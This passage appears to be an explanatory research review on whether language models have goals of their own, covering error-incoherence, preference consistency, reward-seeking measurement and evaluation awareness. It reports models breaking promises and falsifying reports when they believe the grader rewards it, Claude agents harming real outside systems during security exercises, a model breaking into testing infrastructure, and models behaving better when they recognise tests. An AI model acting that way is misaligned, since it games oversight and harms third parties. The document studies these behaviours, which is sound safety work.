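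Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models gave contradictory answers less often, even where inconsistency made up a greater share of their remaining errors. The rise in that share with model size is poor evidence that more capable systems become less coherent in any ordinary sense.

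This flaw doesn't explain the result on longer reasoning, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, and lower accuracy tends to lower the ratio. But the result has other possible explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning can make more of the options look defensible, which would be a property of the questions, not the models. A model that happens to be unsure on a particular attempt may also write more and answer less predictably. Hägele and colleagues' own results suggest that length is not the cause. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

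The researchers accepted part of the criticism. In a reply to RobertM, one of them said that the word "coherence" had confused readers, that they had studied only how consistent errors are across attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what this implies for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

### Do scattered answers reveal anything about goals?

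Someone who doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question may guess B today and D tomorrow because their belief has changed, even though they wanted to get it right both times. Bias is ambiguous in the same way, because a person who always picks B may have a common misconception rather than a different goal. RobertM makes this point by distinguishing ability from propensity. A small network that consistently misses the lowest point of a surface does so because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it has a different goal.

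Quiz questions are therefore a weak test of the inference about accidents. A wrong goal can show up only in a task where the system could gain something by failing. Hägele and colleagues don't believe their tasks had meaningfully misspecified rewards, and they say that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate the error. If so, their experiments are good evidence about how models fail when they are trying to get the right answer, but they mostly exclude the kind of failure whose likelihood is in dispute.

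One reply to RobertM defends a weaker version of the inference. A highly capable system with a wrong objective would have no reason to choose at random, so its failures should be consistent. If capable systems fail in scattered ways, that is some evidence against a wrong objective. The commenter thinks the experiments provide "extremely weak evidence" of this kind, which seems about right. The argument would be stronger with tasks that offer a tempting wrong goal, such as the investment fund task, where several models went wrong in a recognisable direction.

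The safety questions are more closely related to goals, and Sonnet 4 answered one about disconnection differently in nearly every attempt. Graham and colleagues describe two other reasons why answers may vary. The question may be ambiguous, like the traveller's request for a sensible trip, or the model may be indifferent between the options. In an earlier study they cite, models had to choose which country's citizens to save and picked a given country only some of the time. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. If GPT-4o had no preference between the countries, its varied answers were not a sign of conflicting goals.

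### One aim, many actions

A constant aim can require varied behaviour. At rock, paper, scissors, anyone who always plays rock will soon lose, so a good player chooses unpredictably. A commenter on RobertM's post objects that error-incoherence would class such a player as incoherent. That depends on what the experimenter scores. The player's variance is high if the "correct" answer to each round is a particular move, but it can be low if the score is the number of games won over a long match. Similarly, ten suitable bookings on ten different flights contain no error if the target is a valid trip for under £900, but a lot of variance if the target is one particular flight.

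The software tasks in the hot mess study largely avoid this problem, because different repairs count as the same success if they pass all the tests. For agents in general, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent uses from the inputs it gives them, and hypothesizes that the sequence varies much less. An agent booking a trip to Athens might always search for flights, check the calendar and then book, but use different search terms each time. Neither the sequence nor the inputs establish the agent's goal. An agent looking for the cheapest trip and one looking for the most comfortable could use the same tools in the same order.

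### Results from late 2026

Graham and colleagues designed their own test to exclude both ambiguity and indifference. It has 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is all right to drive after four beers, or what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the spread is:

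H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the effective number of positions. This number is 1 when all twenty answers agree and 2 when they split evenly between two positions.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, took an average of 1.06 positions per question across 20 answers. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Copies of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on one narrow kind of material were much less consistent. One copy, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts of itself, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. That copy also became worse at school maths, so general damage may explain part of its inconsistency, but several other copies became inconsistent without getting worse at maths.

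The test is deliberately lenient. Graham and colleagues say that a good score doesn't certify a model as coherent, and many of the questions have answers that developers train models to give. The models also had no tools or long task to work on, so consistent statements within a single reply are not evidence of what they would do after thirty quarters of pressure.

Findings on agents are less settled. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, from August, found that leading systems behaved about as consistently on hard tasks as on easy ones. This fits poorly with the idea that difficulty makes agents incoherent, although the paper measured how agents worked, not how their errors were distributed. It also found that an agent can behave consistently when it repeats one task yet have no common approach across different tasks. In October, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents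 and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still treated drift in long tasks as an open problem. According to the paper, drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. An agent that accepts a slightly more expensive flight, then a slightly better hotel, then a taxi instead of the train may never take a step that looks like abandoning the £900 limit.

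## Assigned goals, played roles and goals of the model's own

The investment fund's profit target, the tallest tower and the £900 limit all came from a prompt. A test that supplies the goal can show how firmly a model keeps to it, but not whether the model has any goals of its own. To find such goals, an experimenter has to change the prompt and see what stays the same in the model's behaviour.

### Where a goal can come from

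Suppose the Athens agent always books the cheapest flight. Its prompt includes an instruction to keep costs low and describes the agent as a thrifty old travel agent who hates waste. The agent may be following the instruction, playing the character, or acting on a disposition to choose low prices that the model acquired in training, perhaps because cheap bookings earned higher rewards. These explanations predict different results when the experimenter edits the prompt.

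| Source of the cheap bookings | Delete the instruction | Turn the character into a luxury concierge | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | They stop | They continue | They stop |
| Character | They continue | They stop | They stop |
| Disposition from training | They continue | They continue | They continue |

Only the last row describes a goal of the model's own. Real results would be less clear, because an agent's goals can come from all three sources at once, and a disposition may appear only in some kinds of task.

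In a well-known example of a disposition, developers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Its training had fitted two goals equally well, reaching the coin and running right, and it had learned the wrong one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal agents pursue in such cases, using over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features drive an agent's behaviour in new environments.

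### Does it matter if the pursuit is simulated?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, treats the goals that a chatbot displays as the goals of a character. In this account, often called the simulators view, the simulator is the model plus the software that samples tokens from it one at a time, and the characters it produces are called simulacra. The simulator is more powerful than any character in one sense, because no character exists without it. It is weaker in another, because it only continues the text, while a character can act as if it had goals of its own.

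On this view, a chatbot that users coax into making threats is playing a nastier character, not revealing its true aims. It can play such a character because its training text covers human behaviour of every kind. Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down".

One response is that it makes no difference whether a model is playing an agent or is one. If a model playing a ruthless travel agent cancels a stranger's booking to free a seat, the stranger loses the seat just as they would if the goal were the model's own. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a character can send email or use the web, the distinction starts to look "a little moot". The maximum-entropy measure would also give both cases the same score, because it uses only choices and their outcomes.

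The opposite response is that the actions match only in the situations observed. A played goal should last only as long as the role. The ruthless travel agent might become generous after one message that changes the tone of the story, or bungle the booking because failure seems to fit the story. A goal that comes from the model's own disposition should persist in both cases. A developer can also change a character by rewriting a prompt, but has to retrain the model to change a disposition.

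The first response is enough for judging the damage from one booking. But we measure goals to predict what the agent will do under the next prompt, and the source of the goal matters for that prediction.

The boundary between the two sources is blurred because developers train chatbots to play one helpful assistant by default. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a model's motivations as features that the model uses to simulate personas and that then influence its choice of words. If that is right, a disposition may just be a tendency to play a certain character, and the table separates characters that a prompt can replace from those it can't.

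### Consistent preferences

If a model has goals of its own, its choices should be consistent even when nobody has assigned it a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 models using 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

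They then tried to explain all the answers by giving each outcome *x* an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ, from the normal distribution, turns the gap in value into a probability. If the parrot has a value of 1, property rights have a value of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If such values also predict answers that weren't used to calculate them, the preferences are coherent in the sense that a single ranking explains them.

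Larger models fitted this description better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers, for example, a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a piano, and the piano to the parrot. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", and report cases in which models valued AIs above people.

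The low rate of preference cycles is unlikely to be noise, but it doesn't establish that the models have goals. A model trained on a wide range of text will have learned that most people would prefer a holiday to a broken leg. If it answers as a sensible person would, its answers will form a consistent ranking, and a model with more knowledge will make fewer mistakes. This fits the finding that the rate of cycles fell as MMLU scores rose.

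The format also pushes models towards showing preferences, because they can't express indifference when only two answers are permitted. In the test about saving citizens of different countries, GPT-4o always chose the neutral option when it was offered one. Mazeika and colleagues reversed the order of the options and averaged the results, so that a bias towards answering "A" would not be counted as a preference for an outcome. But this method records a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. Some of the growing decisiveness of larger models could therefore come from losing that bias rather than gaining preferences.

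A more basic objection is that the model only stated these preferences and did nothing to bring about any of the outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that models' preferences between outcomes did not match how well the models worked to obtain them. The prompt contained no goal, so the stated preferences can't come from an instruction, but they could come from the default assistant character. An experimenter could ask the same questions of a model playing a miser and then a saint. Any part of the original ranking that stayed the same in both roles would be a better candidate for the model's own values.

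### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Most developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model can get high scores by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. The two approaches look identical whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, the researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. Both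 then did the same programming tasks, with prompts that mentioned neither preference.

The researchers instilled the beliefs by training each copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. If the prompt had simply stated the preferences, the model might not have believed that anyone cared so much about quotation marks, or it might have recognised a test and given the answer that would look best. The documents described what each party preferred but not what AI models did, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

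The grader and the users had to have conflicting preferences, because in early trials, models that learned one party's preference treated it as shared by the others. Without the conflict, a model that switched to double quotation marks could have been acting to satisfy any of them.

The measure compares the odds of a behaviour in the two copies:

gap = ln(odds when the grader prefers it) − ln(odds when the other party prefers it)

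If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of programs and the second in 40%, the odds are 4 and 0.67, and the gap in log odds is ln 6, or about 1.8. A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The one exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, possibly because the original model already did.

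They then applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, all before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so better absorption of documents or greater obedience to authority in general cannot fully explain the growth. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

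Another experiment tested whether the model would break a promise, a choice with more at stake than quotation marks. A supervisor made the model promise not to use an editing tool, but the model could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

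| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The late-stage model's honesty depended heavily on its belief about whether honesty was advantageous.

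This is better evidence that the model brings something of its own to the task than a consistent ranking of outcomes would be, because both copies received the same prompt and the behaviour had consequences within the task. A weaker form of the character explanation is still possible. The model may have been playing an AI that is trying to pass its tests, but no prompt assigned that role, and training made the model play it more.

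The results also don't show why the model sides with the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and either would produce the same gap. The versions tested also differ from the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues cite more recent evidence from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is causal evidence, unlike the maps that researchers have only decoded from activations.

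The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, though one attempt on one model doesn't refute the o3 result.

Reward-seeking is also different from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward by doing something the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to spin in circles, hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model may avoid faking a test result only because the grader would probably notice, in which case it is seeking reward while behaving as intended. The two can still occur together.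 In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5 the shift was smaller, rising from 2 points to 15.

### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model a separate trick for every task, with no thought of reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, uses a simple model to ask when it will instead favour reasoning about reward. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its reward. Let *R* be the average reward in those attempts and *L* the average in the others. In the simplest version of such a model, *p* grows at a rate proportional to:

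p(1 − p)(R − L)

When *p* is 1%, growth is about 25 times slower than when *p* is 50%, even if the advantage, *R* − *L*, is the same. While a rare habit is slowly growing, the model gets better at the task by ordinary means and *L* catches up with *R*, so the growth may stop before the habit becomes common.

The variety of training tasks affects whether a model learns task-specific tricks or a general strategy faster. If a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts evenly over 10 tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn each task's own tricks, but with 1,000 tasks it gets only 10 attempts at each. A strategy that works on every task, such as asking what the grader is likely to check, can improve with all 10,000 attempts in both cases, provided that practice on one task fully carries over to the others. *Physics of RL* therefore hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking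 more likely to emerge.

Arguments like this one are mostly qualitative, and testing them requires measurements. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it across different training pipelines.

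How strongly the argument about variety applies to reward-seeking depends on the training run. *Physics of RL* assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also assumes that ordinary skill doesn't help a reward-seeker, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. A commenter objects that if reward-seeking works only for a model that already has the skills for each task, learning it may not be worthwhile. The commenter adds that arithmetic carries over between tasks too, though it has nothing to do with reward.

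So, according to the theory, training favours whatever is useful across all tasks, which need not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Varied training should also favour persistence, which helps with almost every long task. If so, training models on many kinds of long task may make them continue when they should stop.

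### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

In several incidents, models continued when they should have stopped. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models harmed real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic at first thought the models had believed everything was simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning.

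Anthropic changed its view after restarting the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive to the changes. It had recognised its target as a real company but assumed it had permission, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that it lacked permission.

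If these models had a goal of their own, the same outcome should keep appearing whatever the task, even at the task's expense. If they were only pursuing the assigned exercise too hard, their actions should change with the exercise and always serve it. The incidents fit the second description. The models' actions served the exercises, some models tried to stop, and Anthropic found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". The goal came from the prompt, but the models' own tendency to pursue it was too strong, or above the ideal band in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' terms.

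Reward-seeking remains a possible explanation, because solving an exercise both does what the person who set it wanted and scores well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a case where a faulty set-up had made a test impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. That looks more like trying to score well than trying to solve the exercise, though the model may have seen no difference between them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that this sort of misbehaviour is "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles a motive to do well in training and tests. A more direct test for reward-seeking would be to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did.

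### When a model suspects a test

All these results come from watching what models do, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent would do something harmful in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. It will misbehave in only 2% of tests, so the experimenter will underestimate the rate of harmful behaviour fivefold.

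Models can recognize evaluations at high rates. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reading a model's output would miss most cases in which it recognizes a test. The 80% figure would be more informative with a false-alarm rate, since a model that classified every conversation as a test would score 100%.

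Models also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Tests can therefore understate harmful behaviour, but they can also overstate it, because a model may do something in a simulation that it would not do to real people. Anthropic met this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their 30% rate could reflect recklessness or a correct judgement that nobody would get hurt.

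The same doubt applies to measurements of effort and drift. An agent that suspects a test may take more care over its measurements, or refuse to abandon its assigned goal because refusing looks like the right answer. Højmark and colleagues avoid only part of this problem. They give both copies of a model the same task, so general caution would affect both equally. But ten of their 14 coding tests resemble safety tests, which they chose partly because ambiguous situations seem to make models think more about grading. A model that sides with the grader in those tests might think little about the grader when booking a trip to Athens.
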